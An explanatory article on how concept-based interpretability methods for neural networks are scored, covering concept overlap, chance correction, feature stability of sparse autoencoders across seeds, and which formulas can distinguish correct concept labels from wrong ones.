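# Scoring interpretability methods: concept overlap, transfer accuracy and whether explanations can be tested

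## What is a concept-based explanation, and why is it hard to score?

A neural network is a program that learns a task, such as naming the object in a picture, by adjusting a very large number of numerical parameters to fit examples. The parameters don't come with reasons for the network's outputs. A concept-based explanation is an attempt to give reasons for an output by listing properties that a person could name, usually with a weight for each. If a network classifies a picture as an alarm clock, the list might be "round face, strong; bells on top, moderate; flat screen, none". Each property is a concept. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that gives every possible input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present).

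Concept-based explanations are a large part of the research on explaining machine learning. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 617 papers in this field from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and counted 31% as concept-based. The figure is rough because a language model did the counting, and its answers matched the researchers' in 88% of 25 spot checks.

### Activations

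An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of pixel values. The first layer combines these into a new list of numbers, the next layer combines that list into another, and so on until the last layer gives one score per class. The numbers in between are the network's internal activations. A late layer might hold several hundred of them for a picture of an alarm clock, and the last layer computes the class scores from these alone.

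Ordinary training does not tie individual activations to properties that people have names for. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe an interpretation as a translation from a space of pixels and activations to a space of human concepts. Researchers can build that translation into the network with human labels, let the network learn its own concepts, or extract concepts from the activations after training.

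### Concepts from human labels

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts from the input and then predicts the class from those concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed that almost any network can take this form if every training example has concept labels as well as a class label. For the alarm clock, someone would first have to choose the concepts ("round face", "bells on top", "clock hands", "flat screen") and label the training pictures with them. The explanation would then be the predicted value of each concept, perhaps 0.97, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.02, and the weight the second stage gives it.

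This design permits an intervention, which means setting a concept or an activation to a chosen value and observing how the output changes. For example, a user can set "round face" to 0 and see whether the alarm clock score falls. Koh and colleagues tried the design on knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. The best version misclassified 19.9% of the birds, against 17.5% for a standard network, and did slightly better than the standard network on the x-rays. Its concept predictions for birds were wrong about 3% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a probe on the standard network. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to detect a property.

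The 3% concept error is measured against labels that may not match the individual photographs. The original bird labels were noisy, so the team replaced them with a majority vote per species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled "black wings", whatever its own photograph shows.

### Concepts learned without labels

Labelling is expensive, and a fixed vocabulary leaves out whatever nobody thought of. Self-explaining networks avoid both problems. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, began with linear regression, where the prediction is a sum of features times fixed weights. They then let the weights depend on the input and replaced the raw features with learned concepts:

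f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) is the degree to which concept i is present in input x, and θᵢ(x) is its relevance to the prediction. Training rewards concepts that suffice to reconstruct the input and penalises having many active at once. Another penalty keeps the relevance scores from changing abruptly between similar inputs, so the model behaves much like a linear one near each input.

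The network learns its concepts without being told what they should be, so they have numbers but no names. People work out a concept's meaning from its prototypes, the training examples that activate it most strongly. The alarm clock example used here comes from *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024), which shows a correctly classified alarm clock beside the five leading prototypes of its most active concept. All five are distinctly circular objects, and the researchers interpret the concept as "round face". Elsewhere, they describe concept #44 as capturing "rounded faces", with alarm clocks and rotary telephones among its examples. "Dial" or "old-fashioned household device" would fit those two examples just as well.

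A second gap in this explanation is that Sinha and colleagues treat the most active concept as the important one. In the formula above, a concept contributes its activation times its relevance, so a very active concept with relevance near zero contributes almost nothing.

Learned concepts may not match anything with a name. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) includes a small check of this on a self-explaining network trained to read handwritten digits. Three of the network's five concepts corresponded well to vertical lines, horizontal lines and loops, while the other two matched none of the four named properties tested.

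### Concepts extracted afterwards

Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector to explain existing networks without retraining them. To test whether roundness matters, an analyst collects pictures of round-faced things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the "round" side. The analyst then computes how the alarm clock score changes as a picture's activations move slightly in that direction. If the score rises, the explanation is that this prediction is sensitive to roundness. For the class as a whole, the method reports the share of alarm clock pictures for which the score rises.

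Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained each vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from 0.5. Other researchers address the same problem by comparing their results with a random control, in which random concepts, features or weights replace the real ones.

Concept activation vectors require the analyst to think of the concept first, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, lists the usual steps for methods of this type: collect activations, learn the concepts, attach human-readable labels to them, and estimate how much each contributes to the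 prediction. For the alarm clock, the SAE might produce "feature 3,120 strongly active, feature 77 weakly active, nearly everything else at zero". A person or another model would then look at what else activates feature 3,120 and label it "round dial".

Kůr and colleagues point out that when a method rebuilds activations from concepts, the weights explain a modified model that runs on the rebuilt activations, and its predictions may differ from the original's. The researchers prove that the difference in output is at most a constant times the reconstruction error, provided that small changes in the activations do not change the rest of the network's output too much. This guarantee is useful, but it does not show whether "round dial" was the right name. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) raises a broader objection to extracting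 concepts after training, which is that the network was not trained on these concepts, so there is no guarantee that it uses them.

### No answer key

When a model labels a picture "alarm clock", anyone can check the label by looking at the picture. If the explanation is "because of its round face", the picture shows whether the face is round but not whether the model used that to choose the label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge such explanations at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need them. For much the same reason, nobody can compile a set of correct explanations to test against.

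So researchers use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for explanation quality. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had no true influence values to compare their relevance scores with, so they set each concept's coefficient to zero in turn, recorded how far the predicted probability dropped, and checked whether the drops correlated with the scores. For models trained on concept labels, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) lists the common proxies as the accuracy of the class predictions, the accuracy of the concept predictions, and how much class accuracy improves when people correct the concepts. In a survey of 34 practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% named not knowing how to check explanation quality as a difficulty.

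Some models have concepts built in, so their predictions pass through the concepts by design. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that calling such a model "inherently interpretable" is still a claim that needs the same tests as any other. An experiment described in Sinha and Zhang (2025), *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, supports their view. Researchers masked the part of an image that contained a concept, and bottleneck models still gave values for the hidden concept. If a clock's face were covered, for example, the value for "round face" could stay high because the model can still recognize the clock from its bells. Concept representations can also carry information beyond the concept itself, which researchers call leakage.

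### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually computes, and plausible if it looks convincing to a person. Suppose every photo of an alarm clock in a training set came from a shop catalogue, and the network learned to recognise the clocks by their white studio background. An explanation that cited the round face and the bells on top would be plausible but unfaithful. One that cited the white background would be faithful, but many people would think the explanation method had failed.

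Kim and colleagues produced a real conflict of this kind. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. In one training set the caption always named the right class, and in others a random word replaced it at a set rate. A network could learn from the picture, the caption or both. The team tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out which they had used. Accuracy on cabs stayed high, so the networks had mainly used the picture to recognize cabs.

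Fifty online workers then saw heat maps of which pixels mattered to the network, and rated the importance of the picture and the caption. Across all conditions, they identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For cabs and the network trained on correct captions, they wrongly rated the caption as more important. Workers were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Perhaps people misread some accurate maps, but either way, how convincing a map looked didn't indicate what mattered to the network.

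In the same experiment, scores from concept activation vectors closely tracked the approximate truth. However, the method's inventors ran that test, and they reported results for only two classes. Concept scores can also be misleading. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) relays a counterexample with images of lines, where vertical lines are red and horizontal lines are green. A model that has learned to tell the lines apart by direction still gets a high score for colour, because each colour always occurs with the same direction.

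Jacovi and Goldberg explain why the distinction matters in practice. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by how closely they involve people and real tasks. The most demanding kind, application-grounded evaluation, has real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations, and researchers measure whether the doctors catch more errors. Explanations written by humans serve as the baseline.

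Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. They might also see the picture of the alarm clock with its list of concepts and predict the network's output, or say how the picture would have to change for the network to give a different answer.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, a computer calculates a formal proxy for an explanation's quality, without human participants. This is quick and inexpensive, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or the proxy. They list the choice of proxies for real applications as an open problem. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study.

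User studies measure whether an explanation is useful, which is worth knowing, but more of them would not settle whether it is faithful to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

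### Two meanings of "concept fidelity"

Sinha and colleagues scored their network with two proxies that don't require human evaluators. One is concept overlap, the number of concepts that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. When the sets belong to two inputs of the same class, such as two alarm clocks, this is called same-class overlap. The other is transfer accuracy, the network's classification accuracy in a target domain, such as photographs, after learning mainly from a different source domain, such as paintings of objects.

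Sinha and colleagues call same-class overlap "concept fidelity". Espinosa Zarlenga uses the same phrase for how well predicted concepts match human labels, which Koh and colleagues call concept accuracy. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use "fidelity" to mean that the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input, while Kůr and colleagues measure "fidelity error" between the outputs of the original model and the rebuilt one. The plainer names, same-class overlap and concept accuracy, are safer because a model can score perfectly on the first and still fail completely on the second. For example, a model that assigned the single concept "has wings" to every alarm clock would have perfect same-class overlap on alarm clocks, but every label would be wrong.

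## How is concept overlap computed, and what does a high score show?

As a formula, the concept overlap of two sets A and B is:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here ∩ stands for the concepts in both sets, ∪ for the concepts in at least one, and the bars for the number of concepts. The score is 0 when the sets share no concepts and 1 when they are identical. It is also called the Jaccard index or intersection over union (IoU).

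Suppose a network detects "round face", "bells on top", "clock hands" and "handle" in one picture of an alarm clock, and "round face", "clock hands" and "wooden case" in another. Two concepts appear in both pictures and five appear in at least one, so the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4.

Researchers use overlap in two ways. Sinha and colleagues compare inputs of the same class within one model and average the scores, to see whether the model explains similar inputs in similar ways. Other teams compare the concepts learned in two training runs, to see whether the concepts depend on chance differences in training. In both cases, the score depends heavily on the threshold for counting a concept as present and on how many concepts meet it.

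### When is a concept present?

The formula takes sets, but a network outputs numbers. Someone has to choose a threshold above which a concept counts as present. Take two alarm clocks with these activations:

| Concept | Clock A | Clock B |
|---|---|---|
| round face | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| bells on top | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| clock hands | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| flat screen | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Changing the threshold can change the overlap even though the network stays the same. At a threshold of 0.5, clock A has a round face and bells, clock B has a round face and hands, and the overlap is 1/3. At 0.25, both clocks have the first three concepts, so the overlap is 1. At 0.75, each has only "round face", so the overlap is again 1. At 0.85, clock B has no concepts and the overlap is 0. At 0.95, both sets are empty and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

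An overlap score means little unless the threshold is reported with it. Using the same threshold for two models can still be unfair to the one whose activations are generally smaller.

### The chance level

A lower threshold also lets more concepts in, and large sets overlap a lot by chance. Two random sets of k items from a pool of n share k²/n items on average (Kuncheva, 2007, *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*). This formula comes from research on feature selection, where a program picks the most useful measurements in a dataset and statisticians want to know if it would pick the same ones again.

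Sinha and colleagues give their network as many concepts as there are classes, which is 65 for Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. If each picture contains five concepts chosen at random, two pictures share on average 25/65, or about 0.38, of the roughly 9.6 concepts that appear in either, so the overlap is about 0.04. If each contains 40, two pictures share about 24.6 out of 55.4, and the overlap is about 0.44. A score of 0.44 is therefore about eleven times the chance level when pictures contain five concepts each, but about equal to chance when they contain 40.

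Kuncheva's remedy is to subtract the expected number of shared items, and then divide by the largest value that the difference could take. If two sets of size k share r items, the corrected score is

(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

An overlap score corrected for chance is 1 for identical sets and about 0 for random ones, whatever their size. Kuncheva simulated ten random orderings of features and found that plain intersection over union rose as the sets grew, while the corrected score stayed near zero.

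The correction can reverse a comparison. Suppose two models each use 65 concepts. Model A assigns 40 of them to each of two alarm clocks, and the clocks share 30. Model B assigns five to each clock, and the clocks share three. Model A has the higher plain overlap, 0.60 against 0.43, but the lower corrected score, 0.35 against 0.57.

Kuncheva's formula needs sets of equal size, but a network may well report more concepts for one picture than for another. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, give a version for unequal sets, in which the expected number of shared items is |A||B|/n and the maximum is the square root of |A||B| instead of k. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, checked 15 published measures for five desirable properties, including correction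 for chance and the ability to handle sets of any size, and found that none had all five. They also relay a warning that, with so many measures available, researchers may end up choosing the one that makes their own method look most stable.

An overlap score can also understate how similar two explanations are. Bommert and Rahnenführer point out that ordinary measures treat two nearly identical features as different if they have different identifiers. For example, a network might have two concepts, #12 and #30, that both respond to circular shapes. If it uses #12 for one alarm clock and #30 for the next, the overlap is 0, even though the two explanations are effectively the same. Bommert and Rahnenführer instead treat features as interchangeable if they are similar enough, which requires another threshold.

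### Perfect scores from useless concepts

A network can get a same-class overlap of 1 without learning any meaningful concepts. The simplest way is to activate all 65 concepts for every picture. Any two pictures then have the same set of concepts, whether they show two alarm clocks or an alarm clock and a bed.

A subtler way to get a high score is to have one concept per class that repeats the label. Concept #1 is on only for alarm clocks, concept #2 only for beds, and so on. If the network classifies every picture correctly, same-class overlap is again 1, but the explanation is "this is an alarm clock because it is an alarm clock". If the network makes mistakes, the score falls with its accuracy. With 90% of pictures classified correctly, two random alarm clocks both get the right label about 81% of the time, so the average overlap is at least about 0.81.

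The table compares these two networks with one that turns on five random concepts for each picture.

| Concepts | Same class | Different classes | Same class, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 65 always on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| one per class, repeating the label | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| five at random | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

Overlap between different classes reveals the always-on network, and so does the correction for chance. When every concept is selected, the corrected formula gives 0/0, which Kuncheva sets to 0 by convention. The label-repeating network is harder to detect because it passes the correction for chance, and someone who wants concepts that tell classes apart might welcome an overlap of 0 between classes. But its overlap is 0 for every pair of classes, even similar ones. Alarm clocks and rotary telephones both have round faces, so a network with a real "round face" concept should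 use it for both. A simple check is to count how many classes each concept appears in.

Nothing shows that Sinha and colleagues' network is degenerate in this way, but parts of its training encourage it. One term in the training objective rewards similar concept activations for inputs of the same class, which is close to training on the test score. Another pulls each picture's activations towards an average for its class. The network also has as many concepts as classes, which leaves room for exactly one concept per label. Other terms discourage this outcome. One requires the network to reconstruct the picture from its concepts, which is hard to do from a bare label. Another penalises total activation, which discourages the network from leaving every concept on, although the weight on that penalty is only 0.00001. Sinha and colleagues gave one of the rival methods in their comparison the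 class labels themselves as "known concepts".

Even when concepts are not degenerate, a high overlap score is weak evidence of what they mean. The formula compares concept #44 in one picture with concept #44 in another, without using the name a person gave it. In the catalogue photos of alarm clocks, a concept that detects the white studio background would score just as well if it were named "round face".

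A high overlap score can't establish that an explanation is faithful, because the score doesn't depend on whether the model uses the concepts. In a self-explaining network, overlap depends on the concepts' activations, not their relevance scores. Setting every relevance score to zero would remove the concepts' contribution to the weighted sum but leave the overlap unchanged.

It isn't clear that a score of 1 is the right target. One alarm clock may have a round face, hands and bells, and another a flat screen, digits and buttons. A model that described both correctly would score 0 on that pair. For the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, 1 is the right target only because majority voting gave every bird of a species the same labels. A model that correctly detected an unusual pale wing on one crow would score lower.

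### Named concepts across training runs

The random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights. If a new seed leads to different concepts, an explanation based on them depends partly on chance.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, tested this for concepts with human labels. Each model represents a concept such as "yellow head" as a vector, a list of numbers. Vectors from different runs aren't directly comparable because each run may arrange its internal space differently, so the team compared neighbours instead. "Yellow head" should be closer to "yellow neck" than to "green tail" in every run. For each concept i, they listed the t concepts with the closest vectors in the first run (Nᵢ) and in the second (N′ᵢ), and averaged the shared fraction over all m concepts:

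overlap = (1/m) Σᵢ |Nᵢ ∩ N′ᵢ| / t

This formula divides the number of shared concepts by t instead of by the size of the union, so it gives higher scores than intersection over union. Two lists of three concepts that share two score 0.67 with this formula and 0.5 with intersection over union.

Stability is this overlap averaged over pairs of runs that differ only in their seed. Robustness is the overlap between a run on the original data and a run on slightly altered data, with 1% of the concept labels flipped and noise added to the pictures.

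On the bird photographs, with 112 concepts and t = 3, concept activation vectors had a stability of 0.01 and a robustness of 0.00. Concept embedding models, which are bottleneck models that represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, scored 0.03 and 0.02. Random lists of neighbours would score 3/111, or about 0.03, so the methods' choices of similar concepts were no more repeatable than chance.

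By the same calculation, the stability of 0.26 for concept activation vectors on chest x-rays is barely above chance, though it is far higher than 0.01. That dataset has only 13 concepts, so random lists would score 3/12, or 0.25.

Some of this instability may arise because Raman and colleagues computed each concept activation vector by comparison with just three randomly chosen reference concepts, far fewer than the random picture sets that Kim and colleagues used. The perfect stability of 1.00 that they report for an ideal baseline should also be interpreted cautiously, because its vectors only record which training pictures carry each label and so don't change with the seed.

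Stability across seeds doesn't guarantee robustness. On a simple dataset of handwritten digits, where each digit always appears in its own colour, concept activation vectors had a perfect stability of 1.00 but a robustness of 0.12.

### Sparse autoencoder features across training runs

SAE features have no names, and feature 77 in one run has no particular connection to feature 77 in another, so researchers have to decide which features correspond before they can compute an overlap.

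Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it in the activations, and a decoder vector, which adds it to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

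Only 42% of the features met this standard. For an SAE with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Because the union includes the unshared features of both runs, these percentages correspond to intersection-over-union scores of 0.27 and 0.18. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one run. Chance matches are a minor issue here, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never have a similarity of 0.7.

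The threshold still matters a lot. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). In one type of SAE for the model Gemma-2-2B, 67% of the features from a run on 5 million tokens had the same partner in both pairings, but only 2% also reached a similarity of 0.7. With 50 million tokens, the figures were 83% and 29%. The looser count is too high, because it includes pairs such as a feature for medical words, particularly about cancer, matched with a feature for mathematical expressions and code snippets.

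In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and a tenth in at most 5%. The 75% is higher than the 42% for Pythia, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the model and layer were different, the GPT-2 SAEs had half as many features, and only their decoder vectors had to match.

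Overlap also depended heavily on the type of SAE. The main experiment used TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. With an older type, which penalizes total activation instead, 81% of features reappeared in nearly every run, compared with 52% for TopK at a similar number of active features. However, the older type captured 83% of the variation in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for TopK. A researcher who chose between the two by overlap alone would therefore get a less accurate description of the network.

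### Agreement from a shared starting point

High agreement between runs can also result from how they were initialised. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) examined archetypal SAEs, which build each feature as a blend of representative data points. The method's inventors had reported unusually consistent features. Brzozowski and Chung found that all the runs in those comparisons had started from the same decoder vectors, so the runs' agreement after training was no evidence that training had made them converge.

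They then gave an ordinary SAE the same fixed starting point. On image data, the average distance between the features of two runs fell from 0.43 to 0.07, well below the archetypal SAE's 0.24. In a language model experiment where both types started from random decoder vectors, the ordinary SAE converged faster and ended at a distance of about 0.17, compared with 0.35 for the archetypal SAE. The experiments were small, covering one class of images (rabbits) and one layer of one language model, but they show that the original comparison was unfair.

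Brzozowski and Chung also found a flaw in cosine similarity, which depends on angles measured from the origin. If all the activations lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, the angles between them are small, so the vectors have high cosine similarity. The average similarity between the starting vectors in the language model was 0.36, and it dropped to almost zero after the researchers subtracted the mean activation.

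Shared starting weights may affect other results too. In two of the three example feature pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of features, that would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. If they did start from the same weights, runs with different starting weights would probably agree less.

Tying each feature's encoder vector more closely to its decoder vector may be a sounder way to make runs agree. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung report that this makes SAEs more consistent across seeds.

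### What recurring features have in common

A feature's recurrence across independent seeds is some evidence that it reflects the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few of the features recurred, although automatically generated explanations of them could still score well. In the trained model, removing stable, recurring features from the reconstructed activations damaged predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

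A feature can be meaningful even if it doesn't recur in a second training run. Paulo and Belrose found one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where the feature would be active, yet the second run had no similar feature. They conclude that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) usefully divides up a network's activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the network actually uses.

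Gerasimov and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for part of the disagreement. Their unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. Two runs can divide such a region differently. The team reproduced the effect with artificial data in which they knew the true features. When 20 of these lay in the same two-dimensional plane, the SAEs recovered the plane but not the individual features.

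Findings about a whole region may therefore hold up even when findings about single features don't. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, found an average similarity of only about 0.35 between matched features from SAEs trained with different seeds. But a measure of how concentrated the causally important features were stayed about the same each time the researchers retrained the underlying network.

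## Which formulas can tell a correct concept label from a wrong one?

Overlap scores compare concepts with one another and ignore their labels. If an analyst labels a feature "round dial", a separate check has to show that the feature is active on round dials and not, for example, on everything made of brass. The usual check compares the inputs on which the feature is active with the inputs that contain a round dial. Researchers have used many formulas for this comparison, and most can give a wrong label the same score as the right one, or nearly the same.

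### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the comparison for image classifiers. The team merged several picture collections into one, Broden, in which most pictures are labelled pixel by pixel. A pixel on the leg of a black cat carries the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". They examined single units, which in these networks have a separate activation for each position in a coarse grid over the picture.

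For each unit, "Network Dissection" found the activation level that the unit exceeded at only 0.5% of all positions in the image collection. It enlarged the unit's activation grid to the size of the image, kept the area above that level, and compared it with the labeled area of each of about 1,200 concepts. The score was the intersection over union (IoU) of the two areas, with pixels added up over the whole collection. A unit counted as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04.

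*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained. Two areas of equal size reach 0.04 when they share only about 8% of their pixels. But the method also lowers scores by keeping just 0.5% of positions. If sky covered a fifth of all pixels, a unit active only on sky could score at most about 0.005/0.2, or 0.025, and wouldn't count as a sky detector. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. That supports using the method to compare networks, but gives little reason to trust any particular label.

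The team included a good random control, mixing the 256 units of one layer by a random rotation, which preserves all the information the network needs to classify pictures. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the matches depended on which directions were tested.

Human raters also saw the picture patches that activated a unit most strongly and said whether a label described most of them. In the last of the layers tested, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. This kind of human check became common, but it has a flaw that is easiest to see in a formula.

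### Two vectors and four formulas

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that the evaluations in 19 earlier studies have the same basic form, which they call NeuronEval. It applies to any unit with a single activation per input, such as a neuron, an SAE feature or a probe. Every evaluation is a function of two vectors, each with one entry per input. The activation vector **a** contains the unit's activations, and the concept vector **c** contains the probabilities that the concept is present. These probabilities may come from existing labels, human raters or another model.

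Many of the formulas need zeros and ones. The usual practice is to set the highest activations to 1, for example the top 5%, and the rest to 0, and to round the concept values. Write |a| for the number of active inputs, |c| for the number of inputs with the concept, and a·c for the number with both. Then:

recall = a·c / |a|

precision = a·c / |c|

IoU = a·c / (|a| + |c| − a·c)

Here the label is a prediction of when the unit will be active, so recall is the share of active inputs that carry the concept, and precision is the share of inputs with the concept on which the unit is active. Some papers treat the unit as a detector of the concept instead, which swaps the two names.

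Correlation can use the original activations without a threshold. With n inputs, averages μ and standard deviations σ, it is

correlation = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c)

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a unit that detects pets. The unit is active on the first three of six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table gives their scores for four possible labels and adds correlation.

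| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

Recall is perfect for "animal", because every picture that activates the unit does show an animal. Precision is perfect for "dog", because the unit is active on every dog. Only IoU and correlation single out "pet". (Correlation is undefined for "animal" because a label that fits every picture has no variation to correlate with anything.)

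In the human check, raters who see only the most active inputs are measuring recall, so they can't tell when a label is too broad.

### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests of a formula. Both start from a unit and its correct label. In the missing-labels test, they change each 1 in the concept vector to 0 with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they change 0s to 1s at random until the number of 1s has about doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good formula should give the damaged label a lower score. The researchers required a drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and recorded the share of units whose score fell by that much.

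The tests covered eight sets of units from image classifiers and language models, as well as simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. A formula passed if its score dropped, on average, for more than 90% of units in each test. This had to hold for both the real units and the simulated ones.

Some of the 18 formulas need a definition:

- F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU.
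- Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which the unit and the label agree. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on active and inactive inputs.
- AUC is the probability that a random active input has a higher concept value than a random inactive one, with ties counting half.
- AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold for the concept varies.
- Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the averages, and Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of values.
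- Mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on the others.
- WPMI rewards concepts that are present on active inputs and, to an adjustable degree, rare overall.
- An "inverse" formula swaps the roles of unit and label.

The percentages below are for the real units.

| Formula | Score drops with missing labels | Score drops with extra labels | Result |
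|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | pass |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | pass |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | borderline |
| WPMI | 96% | 59% | borderline |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | fail |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | fail |
| Correlation, mostly top activations | 88% | 60% | fail |
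| Precision | 46% | 100% | fail |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64% | 100% | fail |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | fail |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | fail |
| Spearman, mostly top activations | 80% | 60% | fail |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fail |

WPMI passes or fails depending on its adjustable setting. Inverse AUPRC fails only for simulated units that are active on half of all inputs.

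A real label that is too narrow misses whole categories of cases rather than random ones, as "dog" misses all the cats. So the researchers repeated the tests on one image classifier, using real narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and the same five formulas passed.

IoU and F1 pass on average, but they can still fail when the activation threshold is badly chosen. This probably explains why, on the output units of a network that classifies places, their scores dropped for only 57% of units when half the labels were missing. Suppose a concept is present in 100 pictures, but the unit counts as active on only four of them. IoU is 4/100, or 0.04. If half of the labels are removed, IoU falls to about 2/52, or 0.038, and chance can easily turn such a small drop into a rise.

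### Why rare concepts cause trouble

Most of the failures have the same cause, which the following example illustrates. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 10 of 10,000 inputs that contain its concept. The correct label scores 1 on every formula below, and the damaged labels score as follows.

| Formula | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
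| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9995 | 0.5 |

Accuracy gives credit for the 9,980 or more inputs where the unit is inactive and the label is absent, and these far outnumber the mistakes. They also keep the 10 false labels from noticeably lowering AUC. In the mean activation difference, the five active inputs without a label are averaged with 9,990 others whose activation is zero, so the mean for unlabeled inputs hardly changes. IoU leaves out inputs where the unit is inactive and the label is absent, so its score is 0.5 however rare the concept is.

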